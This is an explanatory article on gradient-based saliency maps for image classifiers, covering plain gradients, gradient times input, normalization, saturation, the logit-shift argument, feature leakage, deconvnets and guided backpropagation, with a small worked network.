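# Gradient-based saliency methods: what each one computes and why they test differently

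## Networks, gradients and heatmaps: the background

A saliency map is a heatmap that gives each element of an input, or each region of an image, a number meant to express its importance to a chosen output of a neural network. People mostly compute these maps for image classifiers, which assign a photograph to a class such as "gazelle" or "boat", and lay the heatmap over the photograph to show which pixels mattered. Whether it does show this depends on how the numbers were computed. The main methods, in order of appearance, are plain gradients, deconvnets, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation, Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and SmoothGrad. All seven send a signal backward through the network, from the output towards the input. They differ in the rule they apply at each type of layer, where the signal stops and how the numbers are processed afterwards. These differences are easy to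 miss in the finished heatmaps.

### What an image classifier computes

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, with one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour image. The network passes this list through a sequence of layers, each of which produces a new list. Each entry in the new list comes from one unit, which multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The unit then applies a nonlinear function, most often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A unit is active on an input if its result is positive and silent if its result is zero. Without the nonlinear function, many layers could compute no more than one layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Training sets the weights and biases, and a saliency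 map describes the network after training, when they no longer change.

Every unit in a fully connected layer receives every number from the layer below, so a single unit needs 10,000 weights to cover a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels. A convolutional layer instead uses a small grid of weights, say 5 by 5, called a filter or kernel. The layer slides the filter across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The results form a new grid, the feature map, with high values wherever the image contains the pattern that the filter matches. One layer has many filters and so produces many feature maps, and the filters of the next layer run over all of them. Max-pooling between some of these layers shrinks each feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. Maps nearer the top of the network are therefore coarser, and each entry depends on a larger area of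 the image.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used a network typical of the period, with five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) describes a different design, the vision transformer, as now dominant in computer vision. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another through a mechanism called attention. All seven methods predate the shift to vision transformers.

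The last layer produces a score S_c for each class c, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing each exp(S_c) by the sum of these exponentials over all classes.

A network with two inputs and two classes is enough to show the whole forward computation. Call it the small network. Its inputs are x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 (one can think of them as the brightness of two grey pixels), and it has a single hidden layer of three units, without biases:

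h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = ReLU(1) = 1

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = ReLU(3) = 3

h₃ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂) = ReLU(−1) = 0

Class A has the output weights (4, −1, 2) and class B the output weights (3, −2, −1), so the logits are:

S_A = 4 · 1 − 1 · 3 + 2 · 0 = 1

S_B = 3 · 1 − 2 · 3 − 1 · 0 = −3

Softmax gives class A a probability of about 98.2%. The third hidden unit outputs zero, so its output weights have no effect at this input. The second unit lowers the scores of both classes.

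It also matters whether one explains a logit or a probability. In the small network, if S_B fell from −3 to −5 while S_A stayed at 1, the probability of A would rise to about 99.8%, although A's own score had not changed. Simonyan and colleagues used logits when they searched for images that maximise a class, because the search can raise a probability by pushing down the other classes' scores.

### The chain rule as a backward pass

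The gradient of a logit with respect to the input contains one number per input element, which is the rate at which the logit changes when that element changes slightly and the others stay fixed. One could estimate it by nudging every pixel in turn, but that takes one forward pass per pixel. Using the chain rule takes much less computation. The derivative of a chain of steps is the product of the derivatives of the steps, so a program can start at the logit with the value 1 and work backward layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. This procedure is backpropagation, which training also uses to work out how to change the weights, but for a saliency map the weights stay fixed and the pixels are the variables.

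Each type of layer has its own backward rule. In a layer of weighted sums, each lower unit receives the sum of the signals from the units above it, each multiplied by the weight of the connection. The biases do not appear in this rule, because adding a constant does not change a slope. Convolution is a special case of a weighted sum, and its backward step slides a flipped copy of the filter over the signal. Max-pooling sends the whole signal to the position in the patch that held the largest value, and zero to the others.

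A ReLU's slope is 1 where the unit was active and 0 where it was silent, so the backward signal passes unchanged through active units and stops at silent ones. This rule is called the forward mask. The online textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives an example with four units whose values before the ReLU are 1, 0, −1 and −10. The signals arriving from above are 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1, and the signals that continue downward are 0.4, 0, 0 and 0. The largest signal, 1.1, is blocked because its unit was silent. The signal's sign has no effect, so a negative signal would also have passed through an active unit.

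The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) writes the mask as a diagonal matrix D that zeroes some coordinates and leaves the others untouched. With two hidden layers, weight matrices W₁ and W₂, output weights w and no biases, the logit for a given input x is

S = wᵀ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁ x

and its gradient is

∂S/∂x = W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ w.

The second line, read from right to left, is the backward pass. It starts with the output weights, applies a mask, multiplies by the transposed weights, then masks and multiplies again. The small network has only one mask, with 1, 1, 0 on its diagonal. *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer, 2021) derives this form for any number of layers and extends it to biases and convolutions. A ReLU network is therefore linear in patches. As long as no unit switches between active and silent, the masks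 stay the same, and the network behaves exactly like a linear model with the gradient as its weights. Outside that patch, there is no guarantee that this linear model matches the network.

The same gradient can also be written as a sum over every path from the pixel to the logit, where each path contributes the product of the weights and ReLU slopes along it. A path through an inactive unit contributes zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses this form to compare methods. Replacing a unit's slope with another number changes the value of every path through that unit, so the sum is no longer the gradient. Methods that replace the chain rule in at least one type of layer are called modified backpropagation methods. Because the definition of a derivative no longer justifies their results, these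 methods need a separate justification.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Even a correct gradient may not be the right quantity to plot. The difficulty already arises in a linear model, S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. The weight w₁ is the sensitivity of the output to the first input, or how fast S changes when x₁ changes. The product w₁x₁ is the contribution of the first input, or the amount it adds to S at its current value.

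Sensitivity and contribution can rank the inputs in opposite order. Ancona and colleagues take a model that predicts capital after ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. Someone with new money to invest should choose the second investment, because its sensitivity is 10 and the first's is 1.05. But if the investor has already put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second contributes $10,000.

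For images, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish asking what makes an image more or less a car from asking what makes it a car. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) illustrates the difference with a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. The flowers are no evidence of a rooster, but their pixels can have high sensitivity because changing them in the right way would uncover more of the rooster and probably raise the score. Textbooks still conflate the two. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at", which a reader will easily take to mean that the pixel supported the classification.

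The simplest way to extend contribution to a deep network is gradient times input, which multiplies the gradient by the input element by element. In a ReLU network without biases, the products add up exactly to the logit S, because the matrix formula makes S the gradient applied to x. In a network with biases, part of the logit comes from the biases rather than from any pixel. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) argues more generally that a map with D numbers cannot summarize even a linear model with D inputs, because that model has D + 1 parameters.

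Contribution also has a more practical weakness, which *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out. If black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background contributes nothing, however much the classification depends on it. Zero implicitly serves as the baseline, the reference input that stands for "no information", so encoding brightness differently would give different contributions.

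Ancona and colleagues think that people usually want an explanation to show contribution, which seems right when the question is "why this class?" Sensitivity is also useful. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) proposes strengthening a high-gradient feature in the input, such as a low-pressure system, and checking whether the predicted winds increase as expected from physics. The two are easy to confuse because "saliency" has been used for both. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) reserves the word for contribution, but the original saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues show sensitivity.

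### From numbers to a picture

For a colour image, the backward pass to the pixels gives three signed numbers per pixel, with no fixed scale. A heatmap shows one colour per pixel, so converting these numbers into a heatmap takes several steps, each of which discards information.

Many authors first take the absolute value of the gradient, which discards its sign. A positive gradient means that raising the pixel's value would raise the score, and a negative gradient means that lowering it would. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They suggest that the sign reflects the lighting more than the class, since a dark ball on a bright background produces negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the digits are always white, so the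 sign does carry information about the class. This reasonably supports using absolute gradients for photographs, although "clearer" is a judgement about the picture and not about the network. The same reasoning does not extend to contributions, whose sign separates evidence for the class from evidence against it. The usual way to show both signs is a two-colour scale, with red for positive values and blue for negative ones, while *A matter of attitude* (2023) proposes two separate maps.

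Next, three channels have to become one. Suppose the gradient is (0.6, −0.5, 0.1) at a pixel P and (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) at a pixel Q. The common rules then give:

| Rule | P | Q | Lost, besides the separate channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.2 | 0.6 | Opposite signs cancel |
| Maximum | 0.6 | 0.2 | Negative values, unless all three are negative |
| Largest absolute value | 0.6 | 0.2 | Sign |
| Sum of absolute values | 1.2 | 0.6 | Sign |
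| Root mean square | 0.45 | 0.20 | Sign |

Pixel Q is more important than P under the plain sum, but less important under every other rule. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value of a pixel's three scores. Montavon and colleagues summed the scores, which makes sense for contributions because it preserves their total. In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) compared several of these rules on a classifier that detects damaged grain and warned that the choice of rule can change the meaning of the explanation.

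A few pixels usually have far higher gradients than the rest, so if the brightest colour stands for the highest gradient, the map may come out almost entirely black. A common way to normalize the map, described in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019), is to take absolute values, sum them over the channels, cap the result at the 99th percentile and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. In an image of 200 by 200 pixels, the cap gives the top 400 pixels the same full brightness, however much their values differ. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that Simonyan and colleagues did not disclose how they normalized their maps.

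Rescaling each map separately also removes its overall size. If the highest value is 0.01 in one map and 1 in another, both show equally bright peaks. Tětková and colleagues recommend dividing a whole set of maps by one value, the 99th percentile over the set, so that a faint map stays faint. Rescaling loses more when the maps show contributions, because the contributions no longer add up to the output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) rescales its maps to run from −1 to 1. It acknowledges the loss but argues that this does not affect how people perceive the pictures. That may be true, but a reader needs the original values to tell how much of a logit came from one region.

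## The gradient of the class score, from 2009

The plain gradient map grew out of work that used the gradient to alter images. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues looked for the pattern that most activates a given unit deep inside a network. They started from random pixels, computed the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to those pixels and moved the image a small step in that direction. After each step they rescaled the pixel values to a typical overall magnitude, and they continued until the activation hardly rose any more. In networks trained on handwritten digits or small patches of photographs, most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern. This pattern describes the unit in general, so it cannot explain how a network classified a particular photograph.

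Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, kept the input fixed and took the gradient itself as the explanation. For a classifier with two classes, where p(x) is the probability of the positive class, their explanation vector at an input x₀ is

η(x₀) = ∇p(x) at x = x₀.

Their most demanding test used a statistical model (not a neural network) that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations from counts of 142 molecular substructures. They computed a gradient vector for each of 4,512 test compounds and ranked the substructures by their average gradient. Nine of the ten substructures already known to cause mutations ranked near the top, with a mean rank of 19. Five substructures known to counteract mutagenicity had a mean rank of 138. Epoxides usually make a compound mutagenic, but not if it is a steroid. The vectors captured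 this exception, since the gradient for epoxides was just below zero in almost all steroids containing one. The gradient suits chemistry well because a chemist can picture adding one more epoxide group to a molecule, which is a much more meaningful change than making one pixel of a photograph slightly brighter.

Simonyan and colleagues brought the idea to large image networks in 2013, and they differentiated the logit where Baehrens and colleagues had differentiated a probability. Their argument starts from a linear classifier, S_c(I) = wᵀI + b, where I is the image written as one long list of numbers. In such a model, they reason, the size of a weight defines the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image I₀ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by

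S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, with w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀.

The derivative thus takes over the role of the weights. Their rule of keeping the largest absolute value among the colour channels k gives the pixel at row i and column j the value

M_ij = max_k |w_ijk|

In practice, Simonyan and colleagues averaged ten maps, from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph. They also gave a more direct interpretation, in which the bright pixels are those that need to change least to affect the score most. They expected these pixels to lie on the object. The Taylor expansion supports the interpretation but not the expectation about where the pixels lie, which needs evidence.

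"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" drew its evidence from the 2013 ImageNet competition, in which one task was to name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it. The paper's network had learned from class labels alone, not boxes. To draw a box, the method took the brightest 5% of pixels in the saliency map as a sample of the object's colours and the darkest 30% as a sample of the background's. A segmentation program called GraphCut then divided the whole image by colour, and the box enclosed the largest connected piece of foreground. The method repeated this for the five highest-scoring classes. Its error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had learned from boxes. The same team's entry from the year before had also learned from boxes and had an error rate of 50.0%.

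So the gradient carries information about where objects are, but these figures make it hard to tell how much, because Simonyan and colleagues added the colour segmentation to recover parts of the object that the map might miss. Some of the error also comes from classification, since the right class was not among the network's five predictions for 17.7% of the validation images.

### The gradient of the small network

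At the input (2, 1), the first two hidden units of the small network are active and the third is silent. Only the paths through h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) count, and for class A, with output weights 4 and −1, they give:

∂S_A/∂x₁ = 4 · 1 + (−1) · 1 = 3

∂S_A/∂x₂ = 4 · (−1) + (−1) · 1 = −5

For class B, with output weights 3 and −2:

∂S_B/∂x₁ = 3 · 1 + (−2) · 1 = 1

∂S_B/∂x₂ = 3 · (−1) + (−2) · 1 = −5

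The saliency map takes absolute values, which gives (3, 5) for class A and (1, 5) for class B. The second pixel is brighter in both maps. For class A, gradient times input instead ranks the first pixel higher, with contributions of 6 and −5.

If x₂ rises from 1 to 1.5, no hidden unit switches on or off, and S_A falls by 2.5, from 1 to −1.5, as the gradient predicts. If x₂ rises to 3, the gradient predicts that S_A will be −9, but the network outputs −3 because the first hidden unit has switched off and the third has switched on.

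Plain gradients, unlike gradient times input, do not depend on which number represents black. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two digit classifiers that compute the same function, one on pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other on values from −1 to 0. The two classifiers have identical gradient maps but different gradient-times-input maps.

### Saturation and noise

The function min(x, 1) rises from 0 to 1 as x does, then stays flat. Because of this flattening, called saturation, the derivative at x = 2 is 0, and so is gradient times input, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A ReLU network can compute the same function, for x of 0 or more, as 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2 the ReLU outputs 0, so the forward mask blocks the gradient. With two inputs, min(x₁ + x₂, 1) has the gradient (0, 0) at x₁ = x₂ = 1, because either input alone is enough for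 the full output. A gradient map can therefore have its lowest values where there is the most evidence for a class.

The early papers already described this problem. Erhan and colleagues used networks with sigmoid units, whose output h lies between 0 and 1 and whose slope is h(1 − h). The slope is 0.25 at h = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at h = 0.99. Baehrens and colleagues describe a cluster of data points between two clusters of another class. The class probability peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so its gradient there is zero. They suggest using second derivatives at that point, which show the axis along which the probability falls but not whether left or right matters more. Second derivatives do not help where the probability is completely flat, or with the logit of a ReLU network, for which they are zero wherever they exist.

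Gradient maps of photographs also tend to look grainy, with isolated bright pixels scattered over object and background, possibly because the gradient of a deep network changes erratically from one input to the next. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied this in networks that map one number to another, with 200 ReLU units per layer and random weights. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

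They also proved how fast the similarity disappears with depth. Suppose that half of the units in each layer are active for one input, half for another, and a quarter for both. A unit that is active for the first input then has a 50% chance of being active for the second. A path through L layers stays active for both only if this happens in every layer, so the correlation between the two gradients is 1/2^L, or about 0.001 for ten layers. The correlation falls more slowly in residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output. With suitable rescaling, it falls only in proportion to 1/√L, and the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 for one such network of 100 layers.

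This theory covers networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to lessen during training. They were studying why deep networks are hard to train, not heatmaps. Their result makes shattering a plausible cause of the grain in saliency maps, but it does not establish that shattering causes the grain in a trained classifier's map. SmoothGrad, a later method, reduces the grain by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image.

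### Weights are not signals

Even in a linear model, which has neither saturation nor shattered gradients, an input can have a large weight without carrying information about the answer. Suppose one sensor records x₁ = s + d, the sum of a signal s and a disturbance d, and a second sensor records only the disturbance, x₂ = d. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly. Its gradient is (1, −1), so a map of absolute values shows both inputs as equally bright, even though x₂ does not contain s.

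The problem is well known in brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give the example of a surgeon who needs to know where a cognitive function originates before deciding where to remove brain tissue. A region may have a large weight only because it helps the model cancel a disturbance from elsewhere. Their remedy, now known as the Haufe transformation, replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. If s and d are unrelated, the covariance is zero for x₂ and equals the variance of s for x₁. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* uses this transformation to interpret models that predict behaviour from connections between brain regions.

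Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, applied the argument to saliency maps. In their version of the example, the signal moves the data in the direction (1, 0) and the disturbance moves it in the direction (1, 1). The weights (1, −1) are perpendicular to the disturbance because they have to cancel it. If the second sensor recorded 2d instead of d, the right weights would be (1, −½). The second input would then look half as bright in the saliency map, although the signal had not changed. Locating the signal therefore requires the data as well as the weights.

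How much this matters depends on the disturbance. If it consists only of independent noise of equal strength in every input, no choice of weights can cancel it, and the best weights point in the direction of the signal. Kindermans and colleagues tested whether this is true of VGG16, a widely used image network. For each unit, they compared the direction of its weights with a direction learned from the data, and measured how much of the information about the unit's output each direction captured. The learned direction captured more, so they concluded that the network mostly has structured disturbances to cancel.

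The map (1, −1) still describes the model correctly, because the output changes when x₂ changes. It misleads only readers who think it shows where the evidence is.

### Adding the same function to every logit

In the small network, the second pixel is the brightest in both maps, with a derivative of −5 for both classes. Near this input, a slight increase in x₂ therefore lowers both logits equally. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities do not change.

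Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, turn this observation into a general argument. Take any function g of the input and add it to every logit, so that the new logits are S_c(x) + g(x). In the softmax formula, the factor exp(g(x)) then appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The new network gives the same probabilities as the old one for every possible input, but the gradient of each logit is now

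∇S_c + ∇g.

Since g can be any function, the gradient can take any value. With g = 5x₂, the gradients in the small network become (3, 0) for class A and (1, 0) for class B. With g = −3x₁ + 5x₂, the gradient for class A is (0, 0) and its map is completely black, but the probability of A is still 98.2%.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did this to VGG19, a close relative of VGG16. They set g to ten times the sum of the activations at the upper left position of the last pooling layer. They then made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer instead of at the pixels. The original network's map for "soccer ball" highlighted the ball. The altered network's maps for "soccer ball" and "maze" both highlighted the upper left corner. Maps based on probabilities stayed the same.

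Ordinary training does not prevent a network from having such a term, though one could object that nobody would add one by accident. The usual loss function depends only on the probabilities, so its derivative with respect to a shared shift in the logits is zero, and training on that loss has no tendency to remove the shift. Two training runs could in principle produce the same probabilities with very different logit gradients. The argument leaves open how often this happens in practice.

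A natural response is to explain the probability instead, as Baehrens and colleagues did. The chain rule gives its gradient as

∇p_c = p_c Σ_k p_k (∇S_c − ∇S_k),

where k runs over all classes. Only differences between logit gradients appear, so ∇g cancels. In the small network the result is 0.982 · 0.018 · (2, 0), or about (0.035, 0), and the second pixel correctly gets zero.

However, the gradients of the probability become tiny when the network is confident. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour probabilities, except for methods that suffer from this, such as Grad-CAM. The small size should matter less for a single plain gradient map, because the factor p_c is the same for every pixel and disappears when the map is rescaled. But the sum over k can also be tiny, and then rounding errors or small irregularities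 in the network can outweigh it. Taking the logarithm of the probability removes only p_c, so it leaves a single rescaled map unchanged.

The difference between two logits avoids both problems. In the small network, the gradient of S_A − S_B is (2, 0) whatever g is, and it does not shrink as the network becomes more confident. However, one has to choose a class to compare with. The map then explains why the network scores gazelle above goat, for example, and with 1,000 classes there are 999 such maps for each class. The probability gradient does not require this choice because it weights each of the other classes by its probability.

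Either quantity fully answers the logit-shift argument, but neither makes gradients robust in general. Srinivas and Fleuret also add a tiny, rapid ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss, which is the negative log of the right class's probability. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while its slope can change by 10. The two networks do differ slightly here, and the gradient correctly describes the ripple, but it gives very little information about how the network behaves over any distance that matters.

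Sarpong and Commey's survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), still explains the logit rather than the probability when there are several classes. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that results for gradient-based methods varied considerably between logits and probabilities, but that logits led to better localization. Better localization is a practical reason to use logits in an ordinary network, but it does not rule out problems in a network with an unfortunate g.

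Logit gradients often outline the object, which is puzzling if they can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like. If we treat exp(S_c(x)) as proportional to the density of images x in class c, the logit gradient points towards more typical images of that class. They tested this with 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One extra training term brought the implicit model closer to the real distribution of images, another moved it further away, and a third kept gradients small. They then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients with the image's mean value and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell least for the network with the better density model and the one with small gradients, and most for the network with the degraded density model.

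In a second experiment, Srinivas and Fleuret tested all the maps on the same ordinary network. Maps from the two improved networks identified its unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. This suggests that much of a good-looking map reflects the images rather than the particular network it is meant to describe. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation. Their experiments support the link between density and gradients but do not explain why ordinary training would produce a good implicit density.

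### Large gradients and informative pixels

The plain gradient changes when random weights replace the learned ones, unlike some cleaner-looking maps, so it depends on what the network has learned. Whether the pixels with the largest gradients are also the most relevant needs a different test. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, trained a network, ranked each image's pixels by the size of their gradient and made two new versions of the data. One kept only the top k% of pixels and the other only the bottom k%, with the rest set to zero. They trained a new network on each version and subtracted the bottom-k% network's accuracy from the top-k% network's. The difference should be positive if large gradients mark the informative pixels, while a random ranking gives zero on average.

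For fully connected networks on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the difference was positive at every k below 100%. Across their four image collections, however, Shah and colleagues found that ordinary networks can grossly violate the assumption. Networks with adversarial training, which are trained on images altered slightly to cause errors, satisfied it much more consistently. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the test is limited because nobody knows which features a network trained on real photographs has learned to use.

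They therefore built a data set in which the informative pixels are known. Each BlockMNIST image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten digit that determines the class, and the other a meaningless square with two diagonals. Gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, but those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call the highlighting of the meaningless block feature leakage, because the map for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. They proved that it occurs in very wide networks with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the data.

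Feature leakage is expected from a measure of sensitivity. A network that has to recognize a digit in either block must be able to respond to strokes in both, so changing pixels in the meaningless block can change the logit. The gradient measures this sensitivity correctly, but it misleads a reader who wants to know where the network found the digit in this image. Adversarial training gives cleaner maps, but it does not solve the problem for an ordinary network, because it produces a different network with different sensitivities.

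## Deconvnets and guided backpropagation, 2013 to 2016

Deconvnets and guided backpropagation produce much cleaner pictures than plain gradients, with recognizable edges and shapes instead of scattered bright pixels. Both differ from the gradient only in the backward rule at each ReLU. Their inventors wanted to see what the units inside a network respond to, not to explain a classification.

### Projecting one activation back to the pixels

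The filters in the first layer of an image network act directly on pixels, so one can display them as small pictures. Filters in higher layers act on other feature maps, and their weights mean little to a human viewer. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, therefore looked for a way to show which pattern in a photograph had caused a given activation higher up. They used a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, a design that Zeiler and others had proposed earlier for learning without labels. As a probe, the deconvnet does no learning and takes all its filters from the trained network. It works as follows:

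1. Run the photograph through the network. At every max-pooling layer, record which position in each patch held the largest value. These records are called switches.
2. Choose a feature map and one activation in it. Keep that value and set all other activations in the layer to zero.
3. Undo the pooling by placing each value at the position recorded in the switch, with zeros elsewhere in the patch. If a patch held the values 3, 7, 1 and 4, a backward value of 5 becomes 0, 5, 0, 0.
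4. Apply ReLU to the backward signal, which sets its negative values to zero.
5. Apply the transposed filters, which are the network's own filters flipped vertically and horizontally.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each lower layer until the signal reaches the pixels.

Zeiler and Fergus justify step 4 by arguing that the forward ReLU makes feature maps non-negative, so a valid reconstruction of a feature map should be non-negative too. This reasoning makes sense for rebuilding a feature map but not for computing derivatives, which can be negative.

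For each feature map, Zeiler and Fergus found the nine strongest activations over a large set of photographs and projected each one separately. The projections from the second layer showed corners and combinations of edges and colours. The third layer responded to textures such as mesh, the fourth to parts such as dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varying poses. One fifth-layer feature map responded strongly to nine patches that seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed grass in the background rather than the objects in front.

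Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to improve an earlier prize-winning network. Its second-layer pictures contained artefacts, which they traced to first-layer filters that moved four pixels at a time. They reduced the step to two pixels and the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7. The share of validation images whose class was not among the network's top five predictions fell from 18.2% to 16.5%. This is good evidence that deconvnet pictures can reveal a fault in the early layers, where the patterns are simple, but it does not test the pictures from higher layers.

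Zeiler and Fergus checked their deconvnet pictures by sliding a grey square over a photograph and recording how strongly one fifth-layer feature map responded at each position. The response dropped when the square covered the region shown in the deconvnet picture, and they took this as validation of their pictures in general. The check supports the location of the pattern in a few examples, but the square is too large to test the fine detail that makes the pictures so convincing.

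The same experiment shows why a picture of what activates a unit does not explain a classification. A class score combines many feature maps, and the most active one may not affect it most. In a photograph of a car, the strongest fifth-layer feature map responded to text on the car, while the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest feature map responded to people's faces, but the classifier depended on the dog.

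One can still start a deconvnet at a class logit and treat the result as a heatmap for that class. Samek, Binder and colleagues objected in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) that such a heatmap has no definite relation to the score. Step 4 discards evidence against the class, and the total signal can change from layer to layer, so no formula connects the pixel values with the logit.

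They also pointed out that the photograph enters the backward pass almost entirely through the switches. *Visualizing and Understanding* presents this as a strength, since the switches make the result resemble a piece of the photograph. But the resemblance may then come from the switches rather than from the unit. An earlier paper by Zeiler and Fergus, *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), already contained a hint of this. Its deconvnet reconstructions reproduced many of the photograph's edges in a network with max-pooling, but had no discernible structure in a network with average pooling, which does not select a largest value and so has no switches.

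### A method for networks without max-pooling

In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) mainly investigated whether networks need max-pooling. They replaced each pooling layer with a convolution whose filter moves two positions at a time, which shrinks the feature map as pooling does. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their best such network had a 9.08% error rate, compared with 9.31% for a network of similar size that kept max-pooling.

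This network had no switches, so a deconvnet could run without any photograph. For the first three layers, this directly showed what each filter had learned. For higher layers, it produced no sharp, recognizable structure. Springenberg and colleagues explain that a high-level unit responds to many different images, so no single pattern can represent it. The backward pass therefore has to use information from a particular photograph to produce a useful picture of such a unit.

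Plain backpropagation already depends on the input image through the forward ReLU mask, which blocks the signal at units that were inactive in the forward pass. Springenberg and colleagues combined this mask with the deconvnet's backward ReLU and called the result guided backpropagation. The mask replaces the deconvnet's switches. The backward ReLU adds what they describe as guidance from the higher layers by blocking the signal at units that lower the activation being visualized.

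Springenberg and colleagues inserted max-pooling into their network after training so that they could compare the methods with and without switches. Guided backpropagation produced equally good pictures either way, while the deconvnet failed completely without switches. Because adding pooling after training might have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, they repeated the comparison on a network trained with max-pooling, and guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures.

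All of these comparisons rest on how the pictures look. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) applied several methods to two photographs and praised guided backpropagation for giving the sharpest view of the features important for the classification. Their comparison supports the claim about sharpness, but looking at the pictures cannot show whether the sharp features were the important ones.

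### Three rules at a ReLU

Simonyan and colleagues noticed that most of the deconvnet is ordinary backpropagation. Unpooling with switches is the gradient's rule for max-pooling, and filtering with flipped filters is its rule for convolution. Only the ReLU differs. Let z be the value that entered a ReLU on the way up, and R the signal that arrives from above on the way down. The signal that continues downward is then:

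- gradient: R if z > 0, otherwise 0
- deconvnet: R if R > 0, otherwise 0
- guided backpropagation: R if z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

With signals of 2 and −2, there are four cases:

| Unit on this input | Signal from above | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Active | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Silent | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Silent | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

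Guided backpropagation and the deconvnet both depart from the gradient by suppressing negative signals. The deconvnet departs from it in a second case because it also drops the forward mask, which lets signals through units that had no effect on the output. Surveys sometimes blur this difference. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe both methods as standard backpropagation with negative signals suppressed.

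Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that neither method computes a true gradient, only an "imputed version" of it. The gradient's mask is the slope of the ReLU, which depends on z and not on R. A rule based on the sign of R treats the same unit differently depending on whether the layers above use it to raise or lower the output, which no derivative does.

Reversing the sign of the output reverses the sign of its gradient, so if the gradient of S is (3, −5), the gradient of −S is (−3, 5). This no longer holds for guided backpropagation maps, because the paths that survive for S and for −S can be entirely different.

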